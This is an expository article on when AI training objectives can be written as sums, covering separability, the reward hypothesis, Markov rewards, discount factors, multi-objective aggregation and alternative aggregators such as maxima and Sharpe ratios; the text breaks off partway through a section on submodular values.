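# When AI training objectives add up value: time steps, tokens, annotators, side effects and duplicates

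## What it means for value to add up

An AI system's training objective is the number that training increases, and it represents how good the system's behaviour is. Developers usually calculate it by adding many small judgements, such as a score for each move in a game or a rating from each of several people. Adding is easy and often right, but it is right only when the value of each item does not depend on the others.

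In the late nineteenth century, economists usually valued a basket of goods by adding a separate figure for each good, as Fishburn and Wakker recount in *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences* (1995). Irving Fisher saw in 1892 that this method fails when goods complete or replace one another. A left shoe is worth more to someone who has the right one, and an apple is worth less to someone who already has plenty of pears. Most of the terms needed here come from the theory that grew out of such cases.

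### Two days' meals

Take a person who eats one meal on each of two days: chocolate, fruit or nothing. Nothing on both days is worth 0. Chocolate on one day and nothing on the other is worth 1, and the same goes for fruit. Chocolate then fruit is worth 2. Chocolate on both days is worth only 1.3, because the second helping is a bit of a bore. (Let the order of the meals make no difference, and let fruit twice also be worth 1.3.)

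Value is *additive* over the two days, or in full "additively separable", if each day's meal has a score of its own and the value of the two days is the sum of the scores:

V(day 1, day 2) = v₁(day 1) + v₂(day 2)

The scores for day 1 may differ from those for day 2. What they may not do is depend on the other day's meal.

No such scores fit this person. Chocolate on day 1 alone gives v₁(chocolate) + v₂(nothing) = 1, and chocolate on day 2 alone gives v₁(nothing) + v₂(chocolate) = 1. Adding these equations and subtracting v₁(nothing) + v₂(nothing) = 0 gives v₁(chocolate) + v₂(chocolate) = 2, but this person's actual value for chocolate on both days is 1.3. The derivation works for any scores that satisfy the first three equations, so no choice of scores can also give 1.3.

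Value is *linear* if it is additive and each term is also proportional to the amount of the item, so that a second bar of chocolate is worth as much as the first. It shows *diminishing returns* if each further unit adds less than the one before, as with this person's chocolate, where the first day adds 1 and the second adds 0.3.

Whether value adds up also depends on what counts as an item. Suppose the meals are grouped by flavour instead of by day, with one helping of a flavour worth 1 and two helpings worth 1.3. Chocolate then fruit is worth 1 + 1 = 2, chocolate twice is worth 1.3, and the other totals are also correct. The same preferences are therefore additive over flavours but not over days. Many practical problems with summed objectives come from adding over the wrong items.

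### The test for separability

Different numbers can represent the same preferences, so values that don't add up under one labelling might add up under another. A test that uses only rankings can rule this out. Preferences are *separable* if the ranking of options for any group of slots never depends on what fills the other slots. After a day of nothing, chocolate and fruit tie for day 2, but after a day of chocolate, fruit wins by 2 to 1.3. The ranking for day 2 therefore depends on day 1, so the preferences aren't separable and no relabelling that preserves them can be a sum over days.

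Bergstrom's *Lecture Notes on Separable Preferences* gives a more vivid example of separability failing. A commuter prefers a car to a bicycle when they have ten gallons of gasoline, but prefers the bicycle when they have none.

Economists know all this, but their standard model of choice over time still adds. The model, which Paul Samuelson proposed in 1937, gives each period a utility and sums the utilities, with smaller weights for later periods. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) points out that, under this model, a choice between an Italian and a Thai restaurant tonight should not depend on whether one ate Italian last night. The paper sees no compelling reason to accept that, and neither did the model's founders. Samuelson remarked that the wine one drank yesterday could be expected to affect how one trades off wine against milk today.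 Tjalling Koopmans, who derived the model from axioms in 1960, wrote that one could not claim "a high degree of realism" for the assumption. According to Frederick and colleagues, the model became standard largely because it was simple and resembled compound interest.

For three or more slots, separability is nearly equivalent to additivity, even though it concerns only rankings and involves no sum. Gerard Debreu proved in 1960 that if at least three slots matter, and every group of slots is separable from the rest, then per-slot scores exist whose sum ranks every combination correctly. The main technical condition is continuity, meaning that small changes in the options never make preferences jump. It is easy to show that a sum implies separability, because terms common to both sides of a comparison cancel. Fishburn and Wakker describe the other direction, which Debreu proved, as "deep and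 complicated".

We don't have to check every group for separability. *Utility Independence Properties on Overlapping Attributes* (Keeney, 1976) states W. M. Gorman's 1968 result that if two overlapping groups are each separable, then so are their union, their overlap, and whatever belongs to one group but not the other. With three days, it is enough to check days 1 and 2 together and days 2 and 3 together, and with a hundred days, ninety-nine checks of neighbouring pairs are enough. So if we can always rank two neighbouring steps without looking at the rest, then, given continuity, the total value is a sum of the values of the individual steps.

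The theorem does not extend to two slots, where value can pass the test slot by slot without being additive. Bergstrom gives the example x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂², where more in either slot is always better, so each slot passes. With amounts written as (x₁, x₂), (1, 1) ties with (3, 0) at 3, and (3, 2) ties with (8, 1) at 17. Adding the equations for these two ties shows that any additive scores that match them must also make (1, 2) tie with (8, 0), but the actual values are 7 and 8.

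The theorem also applies only where any option in one slot can be combined with any option in another. This is true of meals but not of an agent's moves, because today's move limits tomorrow's. For this reason, *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) needs stronger axioms than Debreu's.

### Bent sums, disguised sums and things that are not sums

Value can be additive without being linear. Suppose a planner takes the square root of each person's wellbeing before adding. Two people at 1 and 9 then come to 1 + 3 = 4, and two people at 4 and 4 come to 2 + 2 = 4, so the planner is indifferent, although the plain totals are 10 and 8. The planner's sum is not linear in wellbeing, but it is still additive, because the value of a gain for one person depends on that person's level and not on anyone else's. Prioritarianism, the view in ethics that gains matter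 more when they go to the worse off, has this form, and *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas, 2024) classes it with the additive views. Similarly, a curve that makes the third bar of chocolate on Monday worth less than the first doesn't make the value of Tuesday's chocolate depend on Monday's.

Taking the logarithm of a product of positive factors turns it into a sum. Bergstrom's example is 1 + x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, which equals (1 + x₁)(1 + x₂), so its logarithm is log(1 + x₁) + log(1 + x₂). Taking logarithms never changes which of two positive numbers is larger, so the ranking is additive even though the original formula is not. Every factor must be positive, because a factor of zero makes the whole product zero, and zero has no logarithm.

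A minimum cannot be turned into a sum by a logarithm or any other curve, because the value in one slot can change how the others rank. Suppose we judge three-day plans by their worst day, and compare a plan that scores 2 and 5 on the first two days with one that scores 3 and 3. If day 3 scores 6 under both plans, the second plan wins by 3 to 2. If day 3 scores 1, the plans tie, because day 3 is now the minimum in both. A rule that philosophers call leximin breaks such ties by comparing the second-worst slots, then the third-worst, and so on. Tarsney and Thomas note that a version of leximin is separable but still not additive in their sense. It fails the technical condition instead, because no gain higher up, however large, can make up for the smallest loss at the bottom.

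An average is additive only when the number of slots is fixed. It is then the sum divided by a constant, so it gives the same ranking as the sum. When the number of slots can vary, the effect of adding a person depends on everyone else. For example, an extra person at wellbeing 1.5 raises the average of a population whose members are all at 1 but lowers it if they are all at 2.

Finally, some values fall when the slots resemble each other, as with the two days of chocolate. No relabelling makes these values additive over days. Keeping a sum requires either adding over other items, such as the flavours above, or including the resemblance in the formula.

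### Adding over outcomes and averaging over chances

Expected utility, the standard theory of choice under risk, also contains a sum. It values a gamble by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. A coin toss between chocolate twice and chocolate then fruit is worth ½ × 1.3 + ½ × 2 = 1.65.

This sum needs a different defence from the sum over days, and it has a better one. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded the theory, argued that the alternatives in a gamble cannot complement each other because they are mutually exclusive. Only one side of the coin comes up, whereas the same person eats the chocolate on both days. Fishburn and Wakker show that the independence conditions behind the two sums can be mathematically identical, which may be why the two are easy to confuse. Frederick and colleagues nonetheless call them "fundamentally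 different". That seems right, because there is much less reason for a meal's value to depend on an outcome that only might have happened than on another meal that did happen.

Accepting expected utility therefore doesn't commit anyone to adding value over time. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out that, for AI agents, the usual axioms of expected utility allow a complete course of events to have any utility, and that writing this utility as a sum of per-step rewards requires a further axiom.

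The two sums interact. Rewriting a product as a sum of logarithms doesn't change which option is best when outcomes are certain, but it can when they are uncertain. An agent might have to choose between a sure product of 4 and an even gamble between 1 and 9. If it maximises the average product, it takes the gamble, which averages 5. If it maximises the average sum of logarithms, it turns the gamble down, because the gamble averages log 3 and the sure option gives log 4.

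### Rewards, reward models and human comparisons

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error. Its *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, it uses to choose actions or words. The *reward* is the number it receives for one step, and the *return* is the total built from all the steps, usually a sum in which each step of delay multiplies a reward by a *discount factor* a little below 1. If each meal in the example has a reward of 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, chocolate then fruit earns 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, and so does chocolate twice. Discounting changes how much Tuesday's meal counts, but it can't make the value of that meal depend on what was eaten on Monday.

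For a chess program the rules of the game supply the reward. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer to a medical question, so developers learn one from people. This is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. In the form that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, presents as canonical, it has three stages:

1. A language model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person (an annotator) picks the better one. Developers gather many such choices.
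2. They train a second network, the *reward model*, to give each answer a score that accounts for the choices.
3. They train the language model, now the policy, to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with.

The second stage needs a rule that connects scores with choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the probability that a person picks A is

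P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)]))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1 and the formula gives A a 73% chance of winning. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same 73%, since only differences count. If C scores 0, then B also beats C 73% of the time, and A has to beat C 88% of the time. The model therefore has its own additive assumption, that the gap from A to C equals the gap from A to B plus the gap from B to C. Training finds the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. If 73 people out of 100 picked A over B, the best-fitting gap is log(73/27), or about 1.

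Ernst Zermelo proposed the formula for chess players in 1929, according to *Paired Comparisons* (Bradley, 1982). Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry arrived at it again in 1952, and Bradley's interest came from taste tests. In one of their first examples, two judges compared roast pork from pigs on three diets. The first judge picked diet 1 in one of its ten comparisons, and diets 2 and 3 seven times each. The second judge's counts were 7, 5 and 3. The pooled counts of 8, 12 and 10 make the diets look similar in quality and hide the judges' disagreement.

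Reward models normally pool in the same way. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives assumptions under which this makes sense: every answer has one true score, each annotator judges with a personal bias, and the differences between biases follow a logistic distribution, which is a bell-shaped curve. Under these assumptions, the second pork judge gives a noisy measurement of the same true score rather than expressing a different taste in pork.

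AI training adds up value in many ways. The return adds up rewards over time, which lecturers at the University of Washington have taught as the "first simplifying assumption". A language model writes in tokens (words or pieces of words), and since the probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, the logarithm is a sum over tokens. Developers who grade a chain of reasoning may add up the marks for its steps. Fitting one reward model to everybody's choices adds over people. Developers can also score helpfulness and harmlessness separately and add the scores. Impact penalties, which lower the reward of a system that changes the world more than its task requires, add up side effects. If a model produces ten near-copies of one good answer, a sum counts that answer ten times. Likewise, on the total view in ethics, which ranks worlds by their sum of wellbeing, an exact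 duplicate of a happy life adds as much as the original.

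## The discounted sum of rewards over time

Reinforcement learning depends on adding up rewards over time. In 2004 Richard Sutton, co-author of the field's standard textbook, proposed the *reward hypothesis*, which is that all goals and purposes "can be well thought of" as maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives, the reward. If it holds, a designer can in principle turn any goal into a score for each step. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) works out exactly which goals it holds for.

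They treat a goal as a ranking of histories, where a history is a finite sequence of the agent's observations and actions. Since agents and their surroundings are often random, the ranking also covers lotteries over histories, such as an even chance of one or another. One policy is better than another if, from some point on, the ranking always favours the histories it produces. Bowling and colleagues then start from von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms:

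- Completeness: of any two lotteries, one is at least as good as the other. Indifference is fine, but having no view is not.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: if an apple beats a banana, then a coin that pays an apple on heads and chocolate on tails beats a coin with the same odds that pays a banana on heads and chocolate on tails.
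- Continuity: if a banana ranks between an apple and chocolate, some gamble between the apple and the chocolate is exactly as good as the banana.

A ranking meets all four conditions exactly when it orders lotteries by the expected value of some utility function u. So far, u can assign any number to any history.

### Any utility is a sum if the reward can look back

Even without further axioms, there is a way to write u as a sum of rewards. Let h·t be the history h followed by one more step t, and let the reward for that step be the utility it adds:

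r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

These rewards always sum to the utility of the whole history, because each intermediate term appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. For the person with two days of meals, the first chocolate earns 1 and the second earns 0.3, for the correct total of 1.3, while fruit after chocolate earns 1, for a total of 2. This also works for values that don't look like sums. If we judge a plan by its worst day, a day of 5 followed by a day of 2 earns 5 and then −3, which sum to the worst day's value of 2.

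If rewards can depend on the whole history, the reward hypothesis is trivially true of every goal that meets the four axioms. The substantial assumption is that the reward for a step does not depend on what came before. Such a reward is called a *Markov* reward and is standard in reinforcement learning.

### The fifth axiom

Bowling and colleagues found the condition that Markov rewards need, which they call temporal γ-indifference. Suppose the agent is about to take a step t, after which either A or B will follow. Without the step, A is better than B by u(A) − u(B). The condition is that putting t in front multiplies this difference by a factor γ(t), which can depend on t but not on A or B:

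u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

An axiom about preferences should mention only rankings, and this equation mentions utilities. But we can move the negative terms across and divide by 1 + γ(t):

[u(t·A) + γ(t)u(B)] / [1 + γ(t)] = [u(t·B) + γ(t)u(A)] / [1 + γ(t)]

Each side is now the expected utility of a lottery. On the left, the agent gets t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)) and B otherwise. On the right, it gets t·B with that probability and A otherwise. The axiom is that the agent is indifferent between the two lotteries. If γ(t) is 1, both are fair coin tosses, and the agent doesn't care whether t comes before A or B.

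The main theorem is that a ranking meets all five axioms exactly when its utility has the form

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

where t now comes before h, and γ(t) lies between 0 and 1. One direction takes a single line. Let B be the empty history, give it a utility of 0, and write r(t) for the utility of t alone. The difference equation then turns into the formula. Applying the formula again to the rest of the history gives r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃) and so on, which is a discounted sum. A factor of 0 can mark the end of an episode, and a factor of 1 everywhere gives a plain total.

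The meals example violates the fifth axiom for every γ, because it requires γ(chocolate) to have two different values. Suppose one day of chocolate or fruit is worth 1 and a day of nothing is worth 0. After a day of chocolate, a day of fruit raises the total from 1 to 2, the same increase of 1 as without the chocolate, so γ(chocolate) would have to be 1. A second day of chocolate raises the total only from 1 to 1.3, so γ(chocolate) would have to be 0.3.

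### Memorylessness, additivity and potentials

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh had already found a series of conditions, each giving utility more structure than the last. The weakest is *memorylessness*, which means that what has already happened doesn't change the ranking of what could come next. Together with the four axioms, it gives every step a reward r(t) and a positive multiplier m(t) on everything later. Bowling and colleagues proved that memorylessness is equivalent to their fifth axiom if the axiom's factor is allowed to exceed 1.

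Compound growth is a simple case. An investment that gains 10% one year and 20% the next gains 32% in all, which is 0.10 + 1.10 × 0.20. The first year has a reward of 0.10 and a multiplier of 1.10, which applies to the second year's reward of 0.20. A plain sum of the yearly gains gives only 30%.

*Additivity* is stronger and sets every multiplier to 1, which leaves the plain sum of rewards. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh admit that the formal axiom is hard to interpret, so they offer one of its consequences as a check. If part of a history is fixed and the rest is open, the agent can optimise each open part separately and ignore the fixed part. Fuel costs usually pass this check, but a week's menu fails it because the best choice for one meal depends on the others.

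The strongest condition is *path-obliviousness*, where only the first and last states matter. Each state then has a potential, φ, and the utility of a history is φ(last state) − φ(first state). Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's examples are chess, freestyle swimming and tennis, where only the result counts. They contrast these with gymnastics and diving, where judges score the whole performance.

Potentials also matter when developers add bonus rewards for progress because the reward for the true goal comes too late to learn from. Andrew Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 that such bonuses are guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged only if they are differences of potentials. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, illustrate this with a runner training for a marathon. If the runner gets a bonus for each day's improvement and no penalty for getting slower, the best strategy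 is to keep slipping back and improving again. An equal penalty for getting slower removes this incentive, because the cycle then earns nothing.

Some goals violate one of the first four axioms. An agent might have to maximise reward while keeping another expected quantity, such as damage, under a limit. This breaks independence, because mixing two plans with the same low-damage plan can reverse their ranking by bringing one that exceeded the limit within it. A goal that puts safety strictly first breaks continuity, because no chance of disaster is small enough to make a gamble exactly as good as a safe option. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) shows that without continuity, the goal is still a sum of rewards over time, but each reward becomes a list of numbers. The agent compares totals by the first entry and uses the second only to break ties. In the paper's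 example, the agent gives up a high reward to take a safer route, and goes for the reward only where both routes are equally safe.

### What it costs to remember

Rewards that depend on the agent's whole history are hard to learn from because there are so many possible histories. With 10 possibilities at each step, a Markov reward needs 10 numbers, while a reward for every 20-step history needs 10²⁰. An agent would hardly ever see the same history twice, so it could learn little about any of them. For this reason, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, doubt that fully general history-based rewards are a reasonable target for learning. Markov rewards also suit dynamic programming, which finds the best choices by working backwards from later states to earlier ones. This method works only if the value of a state doesn't depend on how the agent reached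 it.

The state rarely needs to include the full history. For the meals, it only needs to include which flavours the person has already eaten. Chocolate can then earn 1 in some states and 0.3 in others, which makes the reward Markov again.

Bowling and colleagues give the example of an agent that wants a high total reward but dislikes variance. It first receives 0 or 1 by chance, then chooses 0 or 1. If the penalty on variance is high enough, it should choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. It can do this only if its policy takes into account the first reward as well as the present. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) extends the idea by including a running total in the state. Abel and Ho note that this allows goals such as keeping a total within a range.

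Whether a goal has a Markov reward therefore depends on what the state includes, just as the meals were additive over flavours but not over days. But the designer has to know in advance which parts of the past matter, and nothing in the training process will show that one is missing.

### Tasks that no Markov reward can express

Abel and colleagues studied the case where the state is already fixed. They imagined a designer who knows which policies she would accept from an agent and wants a Markov reward that makes exactly those policies the best. They proved that no such reward exists for some sets of policies.

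One example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where the state is only the agent's position. The four acceptable policies are always left, always right, always up and always down. If a reward makes all four optimal, then all four moves are equally good in every square, so moving at random is optimal too.

The problem with the meals also arises in a smaller case with two states and two actions, where Alice wants each action used exactly once. A reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal makes both actions optimal in each state, so using the same action twice is also optimal.

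*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the general rule that a set of policies can be the optimal set for some Markov reward only if we can describe it by listing the permitted actions in each state separately. This also means that no Markov reward can make a random policy the only optimal one. For example, if playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability is optimal, then always playing rock is optimal too.

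Abel and colleagues tested how common such tasks are by drawing random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions, using 200 sets for each setting. In nearly every setting, some sets had no matching reward, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. More sets had a matching reward when Alice required only that every acceptable policy beat every unacceptable one, without requiring the acceptable ones to tie. Random sets are not typical of what people want, so these shares don't measure how often real tasks fail, but they show that the failures aren't confined to contrived examples.

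The same paper gives an algorithm that either constructs a suitable reward or shows that none exists, in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. The algorithm works only when the environment is known. Abel and colleagues also found tasks for which two environments each have a suitable reward, but no single reward works in both.

Bowling and colleagues replied to the negative results. Some of Abel's counterexamples involve two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches. These policies produce identical histories, so the later paper's definition doesn't allow a preference between them. Ruling out such a preference seems reasonable, because it concerns something that never happens. But the two-action example breaks the fifth axiom, even though wanting variety is an ordinary goal.

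This way of settling the hypothesis leaves it neither true nor false in general. Some of the same researchers went further in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which names the hypothesis as one of three assumptions that the field should relax. Abel and Ho list other ways to specify goals that can express more than a Markov reward, including average reward, hard constraints, logical formulas about the order of events, and programs that compute rewards. They leave open which is best, because a format that expresses more may be harder to compute with.

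### What a constant discount factor assumes

The fifth axiom lets each step have its own discount factor γ(t), but developers usually choose one constant for all steps. With a factor of 0.9, a reward ten steps away is multiplied by about 0.35. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note that ending the episode with a fixed probability at each step, here 10%, has the same effect. This is a good reason to use a constant factor if the chance of ending is constant, but it suggests that a constant is wrong where some steps are more likely to end the episode than others.

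An important advantage of constant discounting is that waiting alone never changes which reward the agent prefers. Many people prefer $110 in 101 days to $100 in 100 days, but take the $100 when day 100 comes. An agent with a constant daily discount factor γ can't switch like this, because on either date it prefers the $110 only if 110γ is more than 100.

The choice of discount factor γ matters a great deal when rewards continue for a long time. A reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 1/(1 − γ), so raising γ from 0.990 to 0.991 raises the value from 100 to about 111. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) gives this example and also points out that the factor depends on how finely we divide time, since a factor of 0.9 per hour is equivalent to about 0.08 per day.

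Pitis's main objection is that some sensible preferences don't fit any constant discount factor. In one example, an agent walks beside a cliff forever on one of three paths. The low path is worth 100, the middle one 0 and the high one 50. The agent can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back, and Pitis also assigns values to several plans that include jumps. With a factor of 0.9, rewards that fit those plans make the high path worth −30 and the middle path −20, which wrongly ranks the middle path above the high one. Every other constant factor below 1 also gets the order wrong.

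This is because, with a constant discount factor, only the reward can be chosen at each step along a path. That reward has to account for what the agent loses by delaying a jump by one step, and it also determines the value of staying on the path forever. If the discount factor can vary with the state and action, it can be chosen along with the reward, so both values can be correct.

Pitis derives such a variable factor from seven axioms. Four are essentially von Neumann and Morgenstern's. The other three are that actions the agent never gets to take don't matter, that today's ranking of tomorrow's plans agrees with tomorrow's ranking (*dynamic consistency*), and that the distant future stops mattering. The factor can exceed 1 at some steps, as in the investment example, as long as rewards are discounted in the long run.

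For any constant discount factor below 1, some reward gives the same best policy as the true preferences and assigns that policy the correct value. But this reward can rank the other policies in the wrong order, as in the cliff example. A system that is still learning, or never learns perfectly, is always choosing among those other policies, so it could improve its score while getting worse at what the designer wanted.

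Researchers are still developing alternatives to the constant discount factor. *AdaGamma* (2026) concerns discount factors that depend on the state, and *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) combines more general discounting with sensitivity to risk.

### Two objectives with different discount factors

Even if a constant discount factor suits each of two objectives, it may not suit their sum. Suppose a household robot serves Alice and Bob by adding up their discounted rewards. Alice's discount factor is 0.9 and Bob's is 0.5. In five steps, the robot will have to choose between 1 unit of reward for Alice and 2 for Bob.

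Today, Alice's unit is worth 0.9⁵ = 0.59 and Bob's two units are worth 2 × 0.5⁵ = 0.06, so the robot plans to help Alice. When the time comes, neither reward is discounted, and Bob's is worth more, by 2 to 1. The order changes between two steps ahead, where Alice leads by 0.81 to 0.50, and one step ahead, where Bob leads by 1.00 to 0.90. It changes even though nothing unexpected has happened and neither Alice nor Bob has changed their mind.

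Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, shows how much damage this can do. An agent chooses between work and play at every step. Play earns 0.5 with a factor of 0.5, and work earns 0.3 with a factor of 0.9. The agent adds the two discounted totals:

| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 3.00 |
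| Play once, then work forever | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work forever | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But tomorrow the agent faces the same table, so it plays again. It ends up playing forever, which is the worst plan of the four.

Pitis proves that no way of combining the objectives avoids this if the combined preferences must meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, be dynamically consistent and ignore history, and if the robot must be indifferent between two plans whenever both Alice and Bob are. The theorem also needs some technical conditions, such as that each person's preferences make some difference. By a theorem of John Harsanyi, the combined value must then be a weighted sum of Alice's value and Bob's, with fixed weights. Dynamic consistency gives the combined value its own discount factor.

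This leads to a contradiction, because the combined discount factor would have to be both 0.9 and 0.5. If Bob is indifferent between two plans but Alice isn't, the whole difference in combined value comes from Alice, so it must shrink at her rate, and the combined factor is 0.9. If only Alice is indifferent, the same reasoning gives 0.5. Alice's and Bob's discount factors therefore have to be equal, and if they are, a Markov reward works.

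If they aren't equal, letting the weights depend on history solves the problem. After each step, the robot multiplies Alice's weight by 0.9 and Bob's by 0.5. When it reaches the choice five steps later, the weights are 0.59 and 0.03, so Alice's unit is still worth more, 0.59 to 0.06, and the robot keeps to its plan. The same rule stops the procrastinator from putting off work again. After one day of play, work has a weight of 0.9 and play a weight of 0.5, so working from now on is worth 2.70, slightly more than the 2.68 from playing once more.

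This takes much less memory than storing the full history, since the agent needs only one extra number per objective. But the combined reward is no longer Markov in the original state, even though each objective's reward was. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives axioms for a broader class of preferences that depend on the full history and remain dynamically consistent.

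The drawback of consistency is that Bob's weight keeps shrinking relative to Alice's. After 20 steps, a unit for Alice counts about 127,000 times as much as a unit for Bob. From then on the robot works almost entirely for Alice, because of how the two felt about delay on the first day. Pitis accepts this objection and argues that the current generation shouldn't be stuck with its ancestors' preferences.

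The paper's compromise is "historical discounting", which mixes each step's inherited weights with fresh ones. A parameter η sets the inherited share. Pitis tested it on a version of the work-and-play problem in which the agent gradually comes to prefer an occasional day of play. With η = 1, the agent plays once and then works forever, which is worth 3.20 by the first day's standards but ignores the later change in preferences. With η = 0, it plays for five days before settling into one day of play in every ten, and the value by the first day's standards drops to 2.64. With η = 0.9, it plays once, works for 14 days and then plays every tenth day. This is worth 3.11 by the first day's standards, about 3% less than with η = 1, and still gives the agent the occasional play it comes to prefer.

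## Replacing the sum over time: maxima, ratios and diminishing returns

The remedies so far keep the sum but change what goes into it, through a richer state, a varying discount factor or weights that depend on history. Another option is to keep each step's reward and combine the rewards differently, for example by taking their maximum. This looks difficult because the Bellman equation, the main tool of reinforcement learning, is written as a sum.

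### The Bellman equation

Richard Bellman's equation gives the value of a state under a fixed policy. If the agent earns r in state s and then moves to state s′,

V(s) = r + γV(s′)

If the reward is 2, the next state has a value of 10 and the discount factor γ is 0.9, the current state has a value of 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11. When the next state is random, the equation uses the average value of the possible next states. An agent that stores a value for every state can therefore judge an action by looking one step ahead. It finds the best policy by repeatedly picking the action with the highest sum of reward and discounted next-state value, and updating the stored values.

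*Recursive Reward Aggregation* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) showed that the equation works with any way of combining rewards, not just addition, as long as we can compute the result one reward at a time, starting from the last. Each method has a starting value, a rule for including one more reward and, in some cases, a final calculation. The table applies five methods to the rewards 2, 5 and 3. The first three methods use a discount factor of 0.9.

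| Total | What each state stores | Rule for including a reward r | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted sum | the sum s | r + 0.9s | 8.93 |
| Discounted maximum | the maximum m | the larger of r and 0.9m | 4.5 |
| Discounted minimum | the minimum n | the smaller of r and 0.9n | 2 |
| Mean | the count and the sum | add 1 to the count and r to the sum | 10/3 = 3.33 |
| Sharpe ratio | the count, the sum and the sum of squares | add 1, r and r² | 2.67 |

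The Sharpe ratio, a measure from finance, divides the average return by its standard deviation, so it is higher when gains are steady. Neither the Sharpe ratio nor the mean can be updated from just its previous value and the new reward, but both can be computed from quantities that can. The median can't be handled this way, because computing it exactly requires keeping all the rewards.

The stored numbers describe future rewards, so this method, unlike the running total in the previous section, doesn't have to add information about the past to the state.

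### Where the recursion breaks down

Evaluating a policy in this way is easier than finding the best one. Suppose an agent earns 0 now and must then choose between a single reward of 4 and three rewards of 3. From the second step onwards, the single reward has the higher mean. But if we include the initial 0, the means are 2 and 2.25, so the three rewards are better. Tang and colleagues define an optimal policy as one that is best from every state, and no such policy exists here. An algorithm that picks the best mean from each state onwards will choose the single reward and miss the best overall mean.

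Rosas, Hyland and Polani (2026), in *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making*, give the condition that rules this out, which is that including an earlier reward never reverses the ranking of two futures. Sums, maxima and minima meet this condition, although a maximum or minimum can turn a strict preference into a tie.

Random rewards cause a separate problem, because the expected maximum can differ from the maximum of the expected rewards. Suppose each of two steps gives a reward of 0 or 1, decided by its own toss of a fair coin. The expected reward is ½ at each step, so the maximum of the expected rewards is ½. But the expected maximum is ¾, because at least one step gives a reward of 1 in three cases out of four. Sums avoid this problem because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. According to Tang and colleagues, an early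 method for maxima, from 2006, confused the expected maximum with the maximum of the expected rewards.

One solution is to add the highest value so far to the state, as *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) does for costs. Tang and colleagues instead suggest learning the whole distribution of the maximum from each state, but they leave open whether this converges.

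An undiscounted minimum also doesn't always determine the value of a state in a loop. If a state leads back to itself with a reward of 5, its value n has to satisfy n = min(5, n), which is true of every n up to 5. Discounting leaves only one solution, but it shrinks later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 5 ten steps away counts as 1.7, so it looks worse than a reward of 2 now.

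### What the agents learned

Tang and colleagues trained agents on the same rewards but combined those rewards over time in different ways. In a 3-by-4 grid, each step had a small penalty and the goal had a positive reward. Agents that maximised the discounted maximum reward ignored the penalties and took short paths, while those that maximised the minimum reward avoided the steps with the largest penalties.

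The differences were larger in Lunar Lander, a simulation in which the agent must land a spacecraft. The discounted sum produced a smooth descent with little fuel. The maximum led to aggressive thrusting and hard landings, and the minimum to a cautious descent. Subtracting the variance from the sum produced a lander that stayed in the air until the episode ended, because the large reward for landing and the large penalty for crashing both raise the variance.

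Tang and colleagues also trained an agent to divide money among 11 sectors of the S&P 500 share index, using data from 2006 to 2021. Training directly on the Sharpe ratio gave an average ratio of 1.12 in the test period, while an older approximation gave 0.29. A third method, which gave 0.48, rewarded each step with the change it made to the final measure, as in the previous section. In principle this method has the same goal as training directly on the ratio, so any real advantage over it must come from easier learning. But the evidence for an advantage is weak, because each average comes from five runs and the standard deviations range from 0.79 to 1.22.

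*Sharpe Ratio Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) instead replaces the ratio with a series of problems that involve no division. Dynamic programming can solve each of these, but the agent has to solve several problems rather than one.

### Photographing rooms

All these totals depend only on the list of rewards, not on what the rewards were given for. Two photographs of one room therefore get the same total as one photograph each of two equally good rooms.

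Suppose a robot takes one photograph per step. A photograph of room A is worth 1 and one of room B is worth 0.6, but a second photograph of the same room adds nothing. Over two steps, a sum of fixed rewards ranks photographing A twice (2.0) above photographing A then B (1.6), although their true values are 1.0 and 1.6.

*Submodular* functions describe this kind of value. A function F that gives a value to every set of visits is submodular if a visit v never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller one:

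F(S ∪ {v}) − F(S) ≥ F(T ∪ {v}) − F(T) whenever T contains everything in S

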